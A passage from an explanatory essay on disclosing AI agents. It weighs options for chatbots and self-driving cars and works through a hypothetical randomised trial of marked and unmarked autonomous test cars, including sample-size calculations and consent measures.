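| Full disclosure with penalties | Everyone | Harassment | No direct test | Yes | Yes, though a lamp may need a permit |
| Full disclosure with a firmer agent | Everyone | Exploitation | Good in repeated games, suggestive in simulators | Yes | Yes, within traffic law |

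For chatbots, full disclosure with a better-designed agent is the most promising option, because it is lawful everywhere and the experimental evidence for fair or firm agents is fairly strong. Some sales will still be lost, but a company is not entitled to sales that depend on a false belief. For self-driving cars, the choice between marking and a general notice depends on how other drivers treat a marked car once they are used to it, which nobody has measured well.

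### A trial with 100 test cars

Suppose a city licenses 100 self-driving cars that look like ordinary models and have a safety driver at the wheel. National law does not require the cars to be marked as self-driving. The city wants to know whether marking them would do harm, so it makes a trial a condition of the licence.

Each car gets turquoise lamps at the front and rear. Every morning a computer picks 50 cars at random to light their lamps whenever they drive themselves that day, while the other 50 leave them off. All the cars run the same software on similar routes, so on average only the lamps differ. On a few additional days, the safety drivers steer by hand with the lamps off. If people cut in on a self-driving car with its lamps off more often than on the same model with a human at the wheel, they are probably reacting to how it drives.

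The main measure could be the close cut-in, which Jenness and colleagues defined in their Maryland study as a vehicle entering the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the test car. About 12% of the vehicles that moved in ahead of their unmarked car came this close. The city should also count all the vehicles that move in, because if a lamp doubled that number without changing the share that were close, the percentage would stay at 12% while the passengers had a much worse journey.

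The cars' sensors can also record hard braking, tailgating and lost time. People who code the videos for gestures or abuse should not see whether the lamps were on. The trial also has to count the benefits of marking, such as fewer pedestrians stepping out because the person in the driver's seat waved.

How many encounters the city needs depends on the smallest rise that it would care about. Suppose it decides that an increase from 12% to 14% would be a serious cost. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, the standard formula for each group is:

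n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.12 × 0.88 + 0.14 × 0.86] ÷ (0.14 − 0.12)² ≈ 4,430

That makes about 8,900 vehicles moving in ahead of the test cars, half of them when the lamps are on. The city would need about 34,000 to detect a rise of one percentage point, and about 1,500 to detect a rise of five. The Maryland study recorded roughly 1,300 (48 trips with about 27 each), so it could easily have missed a rise of two points.

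The formula is based on independent encounters, but a car's encounters on the same day share weather and traffic. If each car records 20 encounters a day and these are slightly correlated (0.02), the required total rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38, to about 12,200. A hundred cars would record that many in just over six days.

A week would be too short for the trial, because the lamps would still be new to other drivers and the city wants to know what they do once the novelty has gone. It should run the trial for at least six months and compare the first weeks with the last. By then, drivers who have learned from the marked cars that this model always gives way may start to push in on the unmarked ones too. The two groups would then have similar results even if marking had caused the harm. If cut-ins rose over the months for both groups, but not on the days when humans drove, that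 would be a sign that this had happened. A comparison with a similar city whose cars never show a lamp would help determine whether it had.

Attacks are too rare for the city to learn much about them from this design. If marked cars attract twice as many attacks as unmarked ones, the city would need about 68 attacks in all to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one attack a week across the whole fleet, that would take more than 15 months. The city should still report every attack publicly and let other cities add theirs to the count.

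For people outside the cars, the trial combines a general notice with a temporary exemption from the duty to disclose. The city would announce beforehand that half of the cars will be unmarked on any given day, and take objections. Anyone in a collision would learn at once whether the system was driving. The city would publish incidents every month and end the trial early if one group had clearly more injuries. Afterwards it would put the number plates and dates online, so that a cyclist who remembers a strange encounter could check whether the car was part of the trial.

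The city should also say before the trial how it will act on the results. If they rule out a rise of two points or more, even in the last weeks, fear of cut-ins is no good reason to leave the cars unmarked. If they show a larger rise, the city can first ask the company to make the cars yield less readily, then repeat the trial with the new software.
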